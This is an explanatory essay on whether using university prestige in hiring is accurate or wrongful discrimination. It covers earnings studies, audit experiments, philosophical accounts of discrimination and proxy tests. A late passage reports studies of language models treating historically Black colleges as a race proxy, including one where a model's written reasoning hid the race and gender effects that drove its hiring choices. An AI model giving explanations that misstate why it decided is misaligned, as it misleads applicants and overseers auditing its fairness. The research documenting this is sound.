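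The result for prestigious firms is partly circular because Chetty and colleagues counted a firm as prestigious if it employed unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates, given how well it paid. They left each student's own college out of the calculation, and their list overlapped with outside rankings. For example, four of its five largest consulting firms were also in the top five of an industry ranking. But a firm could still get onto the list simply by preferring Ivy-Plus graduates. In that case, the tripled chance of working at a prestigious firm would show that these graduates benefit from the preference, not how well they work.

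The top-earnings figures are also mostly predictions based on each person's employer or graduate school at age 25, because the economists knew relatively few people's incomes at 33. Among those whose incomes they did know, people admitted from the waiting list were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in the top 1%, with a wide margin of error.

These results alone don't justify an employer's preference for Ivy-Plus graduates. Applicants who got in from the waiting list and those who didn't were about equally promising at 18. An employer has a reason to prefer those who got in if they did better later because of what the college taught them, but may have none if they did better because of useful contacts or because other employers like the name. The waiting-list comparison can't separate these explanations.

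### Dale and Krueger's earlier findings

Earlier research had suggested that elite colleges made little difference to earnings. In a 1998 study, the economists Stacy Berg Dale and Alan Krueger studied people who had been admitted to an elite college but chose a less selective one. Twenty years later, they earned the same on average as graduates of the elite colleges, according to an account quoted in Newport's *Does Where You Go To School Matter*. Dale and Krueger later found similar results using the 2007 earnings of about 19,000 people who had started college in 1989, according to the World Economic Forum's *Where you went to college doesn't matter* (2017).

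The two sets of findings are compatible. When Chetty and colleagues applied Dale and Krueger's method to their own data, they again found little effect on average earnings, but an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 1%. Dale and Krueger had estimated only averages. They had also measured a college's quality by its students' average SAT score, which is only weakly related to later earnings among highly selective colleges.

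Their method, which compares people who accepted an elite college's offer with people who turned one down, may understate what the college does for its students. People may turn down an elite college because they expect to succeed without it.

Even at the top of the income distribution, the college explains only part of the difference in students' outcomes. Chetty and colleagues estimate that it causes about 60% of the gap between Ivy-Plus and public flagship students in reaching the top 1%, and that the other 40% comes from whom the colleges admit.

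### What the admissions filter selects for

Among applicants with the same test scores, those from the richest 1% of families were 58% more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than those from middle-class families, which the working paper defines as earning roughly $91,000 to $114,000 a year. At the public flagships, family income made almost no difference to admission.

Chetty and colleagues traced the advantage of rich applicants to three preferences. Favouring the children of alumni accounted for 46% of it, higher ratings for non-academic strengths such as extracurricular activities and leadership for 31%, and recruiting athletes for 24%. Anna's university, MIT, is unusual because attendance there hardly varied with parents' income among students with the same scores. The Ivy-Plus average would therefore be the wrong one for an employer to judge her by.

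The economists then asked which parts of an application predicted success, after adjusting for the benefit of the college each person attended. Applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1%, against a baseline of 11.4%. They were also 6.7 points more likely to attend an elite graduate school and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm. High non-academic ratings predicted none of these outcomes. The children of alumni were slightly less likely than others to reach the top 1%, and recruited athletes were less likely to reach elite graduate schools or prestigious firms.

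SAT and ACT scores also predicted success. High-school grades barely predicted it unless the economists compared students from the same high school, perhaps because high schools grade differently or because some have stronger students.

An Ivy-Plus degree shows that a selective university admitted someone, but not why. An employer interested in academic ability would do better to look at a test score or work sample, if one is available, than to infer ability from the university's name.

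### What recruiters reward

Recruiters at the American firms Rivera studied cared a great deal about where applicants had studied, and some considered even MIT not prestigious enough. *Only Graduates of 'Top 5' Schools Land the Best Jobs* (TaxProf Blog, 2011) quotes a *Chronicle of Higher Education* summary of her research, which advised anyone who wanted a job at the very best law firm, investment bank or consultancy to go to Harvard, Yale, Princeton or perhaps Stanford, with Wharton as an alternative for business students. Neither Anna nor Beth would meet that standard.

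Recruiters for more ordinary jobs seem to care less about prestige. In *Does university prestige lead to discrimination in the labor market*, Georgiana Mihut sent 2,400 fictitious applications for IT and accounting jobs in the United States, Britain and Australia. She varied how well the applicants' skills matched the job and randomly assigned each one a high-ranked or lower-ranked university. Applicants whose skills matched well were 79% more likely to get a callback, but the university's prestige did not predict callbacks.

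*The Benefits of Graduating from the Right University* (Debruyne, Devos and colleagues, September 2026) reported a similar result from Belgium. Real recruiters judged fictitious candidates, and a degree from a higher-ranked university did not make the recruiters more inclined to offer an interview. Recruiters who had attended the same university as a candidate expected to collaborate better with that person, but were no more inclined to interview them. The recruiters were answering a survey and had no real vacancy to fill.

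Researchers in Canada answered 797 job advertisements with nearly identical CVs from graduates of Waterloo, Queen's and Brock. Employers replied to graduates of some of these universities more often than others, Campbell reports in *Study finds grads from some universities fare significantly better in job market*. Experiments like this measure recruiters' preferences, which may not match how well a university's name predicts performance.

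### Why the answer varies

Differences in admissions may explain part of the variation between countries. Belgian universities admit most people who have finished secondary school, except in a few subjects, so a recruiter there can infer little about a graduate's exam ability from the university's name. The name is much better evidence of that ability in China, where elite universities select students by a national exam.

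World rankings are a poor guide to differences in graduates' earnings. *Does Alma Mater Matter* (Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin, 2021) used pay data from the jobs website Glassdoor for 1.1 million graduates of 2,175 universities in 40 countries. The economists tried to separate the university's contribution to pay from the country's by looking at people who had worked in more than one country. Graduates of the top 20 universities in one global ranking earned 50% more than graduates of unranked ones. But a ranking based on graduates' earnings had a correlation of only 0.37 with existing global rankings and 0.61 with rankings within countries. Three Indian Institutes of Technology were in the top ten by earnings, although the global ranking placed them between 500th and 1,000th.

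The benefit can also depend on who the student is. *Making the One Percent* (Zimmerman, 2016) found that admission to elite business-focused programmes in Chile helped people reach top jobs and incomes, but the gains went mainly to men from expensive private schools. In the United States, Chetty and colleagues found similar benefits for rich and poor students.

How much a school's prestige helps predict performance depends on the occupation, because some work is easier to test. An employer hiring a programmer can ask for a program and see whether it runs. Testing whether someone will be a good strategy consultant is harder, so the school's name may add more information. Consultancies may also want graduates of famous schools because clients like the name, in which case prestige could predict revenue without predicting the quality of the advice.

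The pay advantage of an elite education also changes over a career, but not always in the same direction. In China, the premium for elite graduates shrank in the first few years and later recovered. In the American waiting-list study, people who got in were no more likely than the others to be in the top 1% of earners at age 25, and a gap appeared only as they approached 33. In between, many were in graduate school or low-paid junior posts. Hersch (2019), in *Catching up Is Hard to Do*, found that even among Americans with elite graduate degrees, those from more prestigious undergraduate colleges earned more. These results are all about pay, so they don't show that graduates of famous universities were still doing better work.

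## When an accurate inference can still wrong a person

Suppose an employer knows how much "MIT" should count and gives it exactly that weight. After a good test, he rates Anna 0.10 above Beth, so he hires Anna. His estimate is as accurate as the evidence allows, but Beth may still be the better analyst. Whether he has wronged Beth may depend partly on why he prefers Anna.

### Three reasons for preferring Anna

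Gary Becker's 1957 theory attributes discrimination to taste, meaning that some employers dislike dealing with members of a group and will give up profit to avoid it. In the statistical theories that Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, employers without this dislike discriminate because they correctly believe that one group is less productive on average. Phelps took the difference between groups as given, whereas Arrow showed that employers' own beliefs could produce it. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) add the possibility that employers rely on group averages but get them wrong.

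Any of these could lead an employer to prefer MIT graduates. Return to the employer with a rough test who requires an estimated ability of 1, and so a test score of 2, from Framingham State applicants. What he requires from MIT applicants depends on which kind of employer he is:

| Employer | MIT average he believes in | Estimated ability he requires from MIT applicants | Test score they need |
|---|---|---|---|
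| Judges MIT correctly | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Overrates MIT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes MIT graduates | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The employer who overrates MIT and the one who likes its graduates make the same decisions. Someone who knew the true averages could tell that both give MIT excess weight, but not why. Bohren and colleagues show that researchers who assume employers' beliefs are accurate will mistake false beliefs for tastes. Bohren's group also reviewed 105 papers on discrimination from ten leading economics journals. Of these, 49 tested whether tastes or beliefs caused the discrimination, but only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs.

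In their own experiment, participants acting as employers offered wages to people who had answered a set of questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. The employers had predicted that the Americans would do much worse, which suggests that the lower offers came from a mistaken belief rather than dislike. When the researchers told them the true averages, the employers adjusted their later offers to match. Accurate information should also correct an employer who overrates MIT graduates, but not one who favors them because he enjoys their company.

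An employer who knows both universities' averages can still misjudge applicants. If only the strongest Framingham State graduates apply to his firm, the typical applicant from there is better than the university's average graduate.

The 0.3 gap in the language-model experiment could have any of these origins. A model learns from text by people who judge MIT accurately, people who overrate it and people who are snobs, and its scores may reflect all three.

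### The argument for counting prestige

An employer who judges both universities correctly could defend himself like this:

1. An employer may choose the applicant he expects to do the job best.
2. Knowing which university each applicant attended improves his estimate of how well they will do it.
3. Preferring graduates of famous universities does not target a protected group.
4. So he may prefer graduates of famous universities.

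The opening premise is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an employer who fires a woman because he thinks women her age are likely to take time off after a pregnancy, and he always wants a full team. He may have nothing against women, and his statistics may be right, but he has still discriminated by sex. Someone who defends using prestige can make an exception for race, sex and similar traits, but the argument then depends heavily on the claim that preferring MIT graduates doesn't target a protected group.

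The claim that prestige improves estimates is often true, but it justifies giving prestige only as much weight as the evidence supports. It also leaves out the other evidence an employer could use. If he could learn more from an easily obtained work sample, he needs some other reason to rely on the university's name.

A rule can harm a group without targeting it by name, as the diploma rule does. The philosopher Sophia Moreau regards unjustified rules of this kind as a form of negligence, because the employer fails to give the interests of the people he excludes as much weight as his own or other people's. A preference for famous universities could also be negligent if it shuts out a disadvantaged group for little benefit and the employer never checks whether it does.

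Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else could make the decision wrong. Philosophers of discrimination disagree about whether something else could.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Another weakness of the claim about better estimates is that employers can be right about a group only because they act on what they believe about it. Coate and Loury show this with a model of race in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), but the reasoning also applies to graduates of two universities.

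Suppose students at MIT and Framingham State are equally able when they arrive. A demanding job requires preparation, such as learning statistics in the evenings. The effort this takes varies among students, spread evenly from none to as much as the job is worth to them. Employers can't see who has prepared, so they set a test. A quarter of prepared applicants pass, three-quarters of unprepared applicants fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. A bad hire loses an employer twice as much as a good hire gains, so employers hire only people who are at least two-thirds likely to have prepared.

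Now suppose employers believe that 75% of MIT students prepare and 25% of Framingham State students do. An MIT applicant with an unclear result is then 90% likely to have prepared, and they hire her. A Framingham State applicant with the same result is only 50% likely to have prepared, and they turn her down.

These standards affect how many students prepare. At MIT, preparing raises a student's chance of the job from 25% to 100%, which makes it worthwhile for 75% of students. At Framingham State, it raises the chance from 0 to 25%, which makes it worthwhile for only 25%. The employers' beliefs are therefore correct. If they had believed that 75% prepared at both universities, that would also have been correct, and they would have had more good applicants to choose from.

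Spence's employers could stay wrong about a group because they never hired from it. These employers test people from both universities, hire some from each, and find their beliefs confirmed. Checking a screening model's predictions against later performance would not expose the problem either.

No single employer can fix this, because students decide whether to prepare before they know who will test them. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in. Changing a screening model that many employers use could have a similar effect, because it would change the standard at all of them. But such a model could also spread a pessimistic belief that only a few of them held before.

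Forcing employers to hire from both groups at the same rate doesn't always help. In the model, employers may comply by lowering the standard for the group they think less of. Its members then have less reason to prepare, which confirms the employers' low opinion. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv tested subsidies for hiring disfavoured workers in laboratory job markets. The subsidies almost eliminated discrimination while they lasted, but it returned to its old level after they ended. It returned somewhat more slowly after long programmes. Participants' beliefs were slow to change, which helps explain the result.

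MIT students already differ from Framingham State students when they arrive, so self-fulfilling beliefs can't explain the whole gap between the schools' graduates. But those beliefs could explain part of it, so an employer who says he is only responding to the facts may be helping to create the gap.

### What could make the decision wrong

A natural answer is that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. But hiring always leaves someone without the job, and if the employer picks Beth, that person is Anna. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen therefore gives particular weight to harm that falls on people who are already undeservedly badly off, and to harm that builds up over many decisions. On this account, rejecting Beth is worse if Framingham State graduates are a disadvantaged group and many employers reject them. The common objection that one employer contributes too little to matter is less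 convincing when a single model scores millions of applications.

Cases in which nobody ends up worse off are also a problem for the harm account. If a sexist manager fires a woman and she immediately finds a better job, most people would still say he wronged her. Benjamin Eidelson argues that the manager wrongs her through disrespect, by giving her interests less weight than other people's for no good reason.

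Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that an employer can draw conclusions from group averages and still treat people as individuals. The employer must respect something morally important about persons, which Eidelson explains using philosophical work on autonomy. An employer who reads Beth's whole application and gives MIT its warranted weight therefore hasn't obviously disrespected her. The recruiters Rivera interviewed are harder to defend, because they assumed, without asking what choices students had, that those at lesser-known universities had shown poor judgment.

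Critics reply that people's motives affect how much we should blame them, not whether what they did was permissible. If so, the employer who likes MIT graduates and the one who overrates MIT either both act permissibly or both act wrongly, because they make the same decisions. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose that bias is common to all wrongful discrimination. Giving prestige too much weight would be an obvious example of such bias, while an employer who gives it only the weight it warrants would be harder to fault.

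Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. An act demeans someone if its cultural meaning is that she has a lower moral status than others, and if the person doing it has power over her. The employer has power over Beth, but ranking her second because of an average doesn't usually mean that she matters less as a human being. A firm that announced it did not interview "people from places like that" would come closer to demeaning her. In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) describe interviewers in India who screened graduates of elite universities for signs of class and caste by asking about their families. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that this screening demeans applicants by implying that their backgrounds aren't respectable.

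Moreau thinks discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals. It may keep a whole group in a lower social position. It may deny someone a good she needs to be, or be seen as, an equal member of society. Or it may take away what Moreau calls *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to make choices about one's life without always having to treat some trait as a disadvantage. One rejection probably does none of these things to Beth. If every large employer marked her down for the same reason, she might have to treat her university as a disadvantage in every career she considered. But Moreau does not think people are entitled to this freedom when it would unduly damage other people's interests, and employers and their customers have an interest in competent staff. Sangiovanni (2024), in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, objects that Moreau never explains in detail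 when or why a group's lower position is wrong.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, now doubts that any single account can explain what makes discrimination wrong. He finds that the main accounts handle standard cases of direct discrimination reasonably well but have more trouble with implicit bias, indirect discrimination and algorithms.

### Carrying an old injustice forward

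Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) makes a separate argument that applies even to perfectly accurate predictions. It gives the hypothetical example of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it uses the harm Amy has already suffered as a reason to make her even worse off. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*.

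Hellman's example from hiring is Aliyah, who went to a poor school because the state distributed money unfairly, and who lacks skills that employers look for. An employer who turns her down for that reason is right about her skills, but he is acting on a direct effect of the injustice and making its consequences worse. Hellman thinks this gives him a moral reason to hire her, though he may have stronger reasons not to. Hellman accepts that this reason may matter only when candidates are close, which Anna and Beth are, with a gap of 0.10.

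Whether this helps Beth depends on why she went to Framingham State. She may have been a victim of injustice or just liked the campus, and her university's name doesn't show which. Hellman says people should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason is weaker when injustice is a less likely explanation.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks this puts too much emphasis on the past. He is concerned with inequality along lines of race or sex because it sustains stereotypes and cuts people off from opportunities. Accurate selection tends to reproduce this inequality, and would do so even if employers could see the future. His argument doesn't depend on how the inequality arose, or on whether anyone was treated unfairly when it was reproduced.

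Imperfect predictions make the pattern worse because the strongest members of a disadvantaged group get lower estimates than equally strong people from elsewhere. The same thing happened to equally able applicants from MIT and Framingham State, who got different estimates after the rough test.

For Eidelson, Beth may have no personal complaint, yet society could still have good reason to discourage employers from relying on prestige. Whether it does would depend on whom the practice excludes and whether discouraging it would help. He gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules to help a disadvantaged group. If many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes, the stricter rules may have been better for them.

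### Are Framingham State graduates a social group?

Several of these accounts give more protection to members of socially salient groups. Framingham State graduates probably aren't such a group, because the name of a person's university matters little outside hiring.

The case is stronger for people with little education. In a survey of American patients that Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen cite, the most common kind of discrimination was by race, followed by education or income. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), the philosopher Michael Sandel calls credentialism the last acceptable prejudice. He argues that many educated people who would be ashamed of racism or sexism look down on the less educated without embarrassment. He draws on 2018 research by Toon Kuppens and other social psychologists, which found that highly educated people had more negative attitudes towards less educated people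 than towards other highly educated people. Participants also blamed the less educated for their situation more than they blamed poor or working-class people for theirs.

One reply is that education, unlike race, often affects how well someone can do a job. Sandel can accept this, since wanting a competent dentist doesn't require contempt for people who couldn't become one. Another reply is that not every disadvantage a badly off group suffers is discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that low intelligence is associated with poverty, but that it would be odd to call a university discriminatory for considering intelligence in admissions.

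Neither Sandel's argument nor the psychologists' evidence transfers easily to Beth, because she has a degree. People may look down on her university in a similar way, but the experiments compared levels of education, not famous and obscure universities.

She might have a better claim based on class. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that poor people face stereotypes, slurs and exclusion in many areas of life, much as other protected groups do. They argue that if the law should forbid direct discrimination by race, sex and caste, it should also forbid it by class. But if the law should forbid indirect class discrimination too, a great many ordinary laws and policies would become suspect because they leave poor people worse off. A preference for expensive universities could be one such policy. They present this as a puzzle, since anyone who finds the conclusion too radical has to reject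 one of the steps that led to it.

### Three harder comparisons

Suppose Beth won a place at MIT and turned it down because she couldn't afford it. If the employer doesn't know this, he may reasonably judge her by Framingham State's average. If she tells him and he ignores it, he gives too much weight to whatever part of MIT's prestige comes from its selective admissions.

He would also be compounding an injustice if Beth couldn't pay because her parents had faced racial discrimination at work. If the cause were a failed harvest on the family farm, he would be compounding a misfortune, and Hellman is less sure that employers have a duty not to do that. Asking applicants about offers they declined would help Beth, but not someone equally able who never applied to MIT because she knew she couldn't pay.

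Next, suppose Carla and Dev were equally promising at 18 and both ended up on an elite college's waiting list, like the applicants in the American study. The college needed an oboist and took Carla. If it taught her useful skills, an employer may be right to expect more of her than of Dev. Dev has been unlucky, but under most of the accounts he has little to complain about. As far as anyone knows, he doesn't belong to a disadvantaged group, and the college didn't treat him unjustly by choosing an oboist.

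Dev has a stronger complaint if the college taught Carla nothing relevant to the job. The employer's belief that she will do better is then false, and the employer is giving her credit because an orchestra had a vacancy. The case also changes if the college took Carla because her father had studied there. Preferring the children of alumni is arguably unfair, so an employer who then prefers Carla may be extending that unfairness, even if she really did learn more.

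Finally, suppose the job is designing computer chips, and Anna spent a year making chips in an MIT laboratory while Beth's university had no such course. The employer has a good reason to prefer Anna that has nothing to do with MIT's fame. To check that he is crediting her experience and not the university's name, he can ask whether he would give the same credit to someone who had taken an equivalent course at a university he had never heard of.

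Even here, Hellman would want him to consider why Beth lacked the training. If her state had unfairly underfunded its public universities, her position would resemble Aliyah's. How much this should count depends on the job and the consequences of hiring someone less prepared. He might reasonably hire and train Beth if she could learn the work in a month, but he probably shouldn't if a mistake in her first week could ruin a production run. In either case, he could ask applicants for experience making chips without considering which university they attended.

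## When prestige stands in for race, class or origin

An employer who never learns applicants' race can still treat them differently by race if he relies on something correlated with it, such as the university they attended. Statisticians and lawyers call such a variable a *proxy*, meaning that its influence on a decision comes partly or wholly from its correlation with another trait.

Correlation with race isn't enough to make a school's name a proxy for race. Suppose Black applicants are less likely than white applicants to have gone to MIT. An employer may still value an MIT degree only because MIT graduates write better code. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore defines proxy discrimination by what a program uses, not just by whether its results differ between groups. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*,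 similarly look for a part of a model that closely tracks a protected trait and also affects the model's output.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy only if its power to predict the outcome comes entirely from its link to a demographic group. Prestige would rarely qualify, because some of its predictive power probably has other sources. Under the broader definition, prestige can be partly a proxy, and it is useful to ask how much of its predictive power comes from its link to a demographic group.

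### Four links between a school and a trait

Suppose a firm prefers graduates of famous universities and interviews few Black applicants. Prestige may be correlated with race but predict performance for reasons unrelated to race. In that case, prestige would not be a proxy for race, although the preference could still be unlawful because of its effects.

Prestige may instead predict performance partly *because* it is correlated with race. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that uses surname changes and the number of joint accounts to predict which borrowers will default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, surname changes and joint accounts no longer predict anything. They had predicted default only because they indicated who was divorced, and US law forbids lenders to refuse a loan because an applicant is divorced.

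A language model can also infer an applicant's race from their school and treat them differently because of it. Howard University is historically Black, and a model may have learned this from its training text. It could then score Howard graduates differently even if no hiring data linked Howard to good or bad work.

A manager who doesn't want Black colleagues may deliberately reject Howard graduates and claim the reason is their university, which is disparate treatment.

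The same links can exist with class and national origin. A degree from the University of Lagos is strong evidence that someone has lived in Nigeria, although most Nigerians never studied there. Fagan describes a similar asymmetry in which an accent can reveal that a person was born abroad, even though many people born abroad don't have one.

Because of this asymmetry, checking only the overall correlation can miss the problem. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, recommends checking each value of a variable separately. Suppose 10% of a firm's applicants are Black, but 80% of those from Howard are. Knowing that an applicant attended Howard raises the odds that they are Black from 1:9 to 4:1, a 36-fold increase. For a university where 15% of applicants are Black, the odds rise only about 1.6-fold. If Howard supplies one applicant in 500, the firm's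 data may show almost no overall correlation between race and university, yet a model that uses university as an input still has strong evidence of the race of each Howard applicant.

### The regression test

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove proxy effects from a model without discarding the variables that carry them. The test associated with their work compares two regressions, which are formulas fitted to past data to predict an outcome. One predicts performance from prestige and other permitted information, and the other adds the protected trait. The coefficient on prestige is the predicted performance gap between graduates of famous and ordinary universities who are otherwise alike in the data. If adding the trait hardly changes this coefficient, prestige wasn't standing in for the trait, but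 if the coefficient falls, some of prestige's predictive power came from its correlation with the trait.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test for proxy discrimination in machine learning. An auditor builds one model that includes a trait such as race and another that leaves it out, then compares how heavily each model uses the suspected proxy.

Here is a hypothetical case. In a firm's records, a degree from a famous university adds 0.2 to a person's performance rating, and belonging to group A adds 1. Nothing else matters. Of the staff from famous universities, 80% belong to group A, compared with 50% of the others. If the firm leaves group membership out of the regression, the coefficient on prestige is:

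0.2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5

If the firm puts group membership in, the coefficient falls to 0.2. The other 0.3 came from who attends famous universities.

Suppose Anna and Beth, who have the same ethnicity, both belong to group A. A model that ignores group membership still puts Anna 0.5 ahead. Of that gap, 0.3 arises because fewer graduates of universities like Beth's belong to group A, even though Beth does. A proxy for race can therefore harm people of any race who attended a university where fewer graduates belong to the favored group.

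Pope and Sydnor's method fits the regression with the trait included. When the model scores applicants, as Fagan describes the method, it sets the trait's coefficient to zero, so that nobody gains or loses points for belonging to a group. The firm then has four options:

| Model | Anna's lead over Beth | Points for belonging to group A |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the trait | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses the trait | 0.2 | 1 |
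| Pope and Sydnor's method | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leaves out both prestige and the trait | 0 | 0 |

An employer who doesn't know which group applicants belong to will predict ratings most accurately by giving prestige its full weight of 0.5. More than half of that weight comes from using prestige to guess group membership, so prestige can act as a proxy for group even when the employer doesn't overweight it.

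### Why the trait has to be in the data

If the firm has no record of who belongs to group A, it can't tell how to divide the 0.5. Deleting race from the data therefore doesn't stop prestige from acting as a proxy, and it prevents anyone from checking whether it does. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected traits, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of other variables. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) also argues that hiding demographic traits from algorithms is ineffective, and proposes collecting more information about individuals in disadvantaged groups. For Beth, that might mean a work test, which would make her university's average matter less.

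Lenders rarely know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are often wrong, which weakens the test. If the firm records group membership inaccurately, the coefficient on prestige might fall only from 0.5 to 0.35, and the firm would underestimate how much prestige was acting as a proxy for group membership.

Fagan notes that scholars disagree about whether putting race into a model, even to remove its influence, could legally count as intentional discrimination. This objection could also apply to Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses race to build the model even though the model gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race.

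The method also faces statistical objections. Fagan cites work by Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showing that it is often valid only if the protected trait is independent of the other predictors. A proxy, by definition, is not independent of the trait. He also cites Talia Gillis, who warns that when many variables are correlated with race, estimates of how much each one reflects race become unstable.

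Even an accurate test doesn't show why the trait predicts the outcome. The coefficient on prestige would be 0.2 whether supervisors give members of group A undeserved praise or members of group A do better work because they had better maths teaching as children. In the first case, ignoring the extra point would improve predictions of real performance. In the second, it would make them slightly less accurate, unless the firm tested applicants' maths directly.

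Some of that 0.2 may also be a proxy for a trait the firm didn't include. Many elite American colleges favour applicants from the richest families, so the firm would have to add parental income to find out how much of the 0.2 reflects class. Few employers know their applicants' parental income, and asking for it would create a temptation to discriminate.

### Elite degrees and race in a field experiment

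An experiment can separate race from prestige by varying them independently. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis did this in *Discrimination in the Credential Society* (2015). He answered about 1,000 American job advertisements with fictitious applications, using names to suggest that candidates were Black or white. Some candidates had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, and others had degrees from less selective public universities in the same states or regions.

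Among candidates with elite degrees, employers responded to nearly 18% of white candidates and 13% of Black candidates. Among those with less selective degrees, they responded to just over 11% of white candidates and under 7% of Black candidates. An elite degree raised the response rate by roughly 6 percentage points for both groups, so the employers' preference for prestige can't have been only a preference for white candidates.

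But the elite degree didn't remove the effect of race. A Black graduate of Harvard did only slightly better than a white graduate of a much less selective university. Employers who replied to Black candidates were also hiring for lower-paid jobs on average. If employers had worried only about the quality of a Black applicant's education, a Harvard degree should have reassured them. The experiment doesn't show what their other reasons were, and the names may have suggested social class as well as race.

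### When a model infers race from a college

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models respond to race when an applicant's college is the only clue. They took anonymised résumés from IT workers and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a particular college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities but predominantly white. Four openly available models decided whether to interview each applicant for a job at Meta, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

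All four models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal processing, which represents text as long lists of numbers. They compared the numbers for made-up applications from Black and white people, and treated the average difference as the model's "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender the same way. While the model read the real résumés, they moved its numbers to the midpoint of both directions, so that the text registered as neither Black nor white and neither male nor female.

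The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview the applicants from Howard and Morehouse, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The race direction came from a separate set of applications that used names, not colleges, to indicate race. The edit also reduced the college gap, which suggests that the models were treating the colleges partly as evidence of race. A preference for prestige is unlikely to explain the gap, because Georgetown and Emory usually rank higher than Howard and Morehouse.

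The evidence isn't conclusive. The edit neutralised gender as well as race, and Morehouse is a men's college. The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate in this test from about 54% to 69%, so it changed more than the racial gap.

Reading a model's explanations may not reveal such a bias. Karvonen and Marks checked this in related tests that used names instead of colleges. In one, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. Changing the name reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted a Black woman with a military background because her skills were transferable and rejected a white man with the same résumé partly because his experience was mainly in government. Either explanation would have looked reasonable on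 its own. Nobody ran this check on the college résumés, but there is little reason to expect those explanations to reveal more.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applications, using the applicant's university as a clue to race. One version named Howard, and the other named Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. When the applications included only a credit score, four models quoted Howard applicants higher average interest rates, by up to 0.42 percentage points, while the fifth quoted them rates 0.13 points lower. When the applications also included income, debts and other financial details, all five quoted Howard applicants higher rates, by 0.01 to 0.16 points. The gap shrank for three of the four models that had already quoted them higher rates, but grew from 0.01 to 0.16 points for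 the other. On a typical loan of $285,000, 0.16 points adds about $450 in the first year.

The three gaps that shrank are what we would expect if those models were partly using the university as a proxy for missing financial information, but the one that grew needs another explanation. Brigham Young also differs from Howard in religion, since nearly all its students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the models might have been favoring whatever they associate with that church. Cook and Kazinnik found that both universities' names strongly activated the models' internal representation of race, which makes race a plausible explanation but doesn't prove that it caused the gap. When they adjusted that representation, the average size of the gap fell by more than half in one model, by about 10% to 20% in three others and not at all in the fifth. They chose the adjustment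 strength that worked best on these same applications, so the gap might shrink less on new ones.

Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and their results can't be averaged into a general bias for or against Black applicants. The direction of the bias may depend on the model, the task or which universities the researchers compared.

### Lending by school

Real lenders have also used applicants' schools. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks, considered education alongside credit history. In 2019, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported on the company's results under a testing plan the two had agreed on. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the comparison showed no disparities by race, sex or age that required further analysis.

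The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reached a more critical conclusion in *Educational Redlining* (2020). It asked Upstart for quotes on a five-year, $30,000 loan for a fictional borrower, changing only the university. The borrower would have paid about $3,500 more as a Howard graduate than as a New York University graduate, and about $1,700 more as a graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the report. The quotes show that the university affected this borrower's price, but they don't show why. The gap could have come from race or from differences in graduates' incomes or repayment records.

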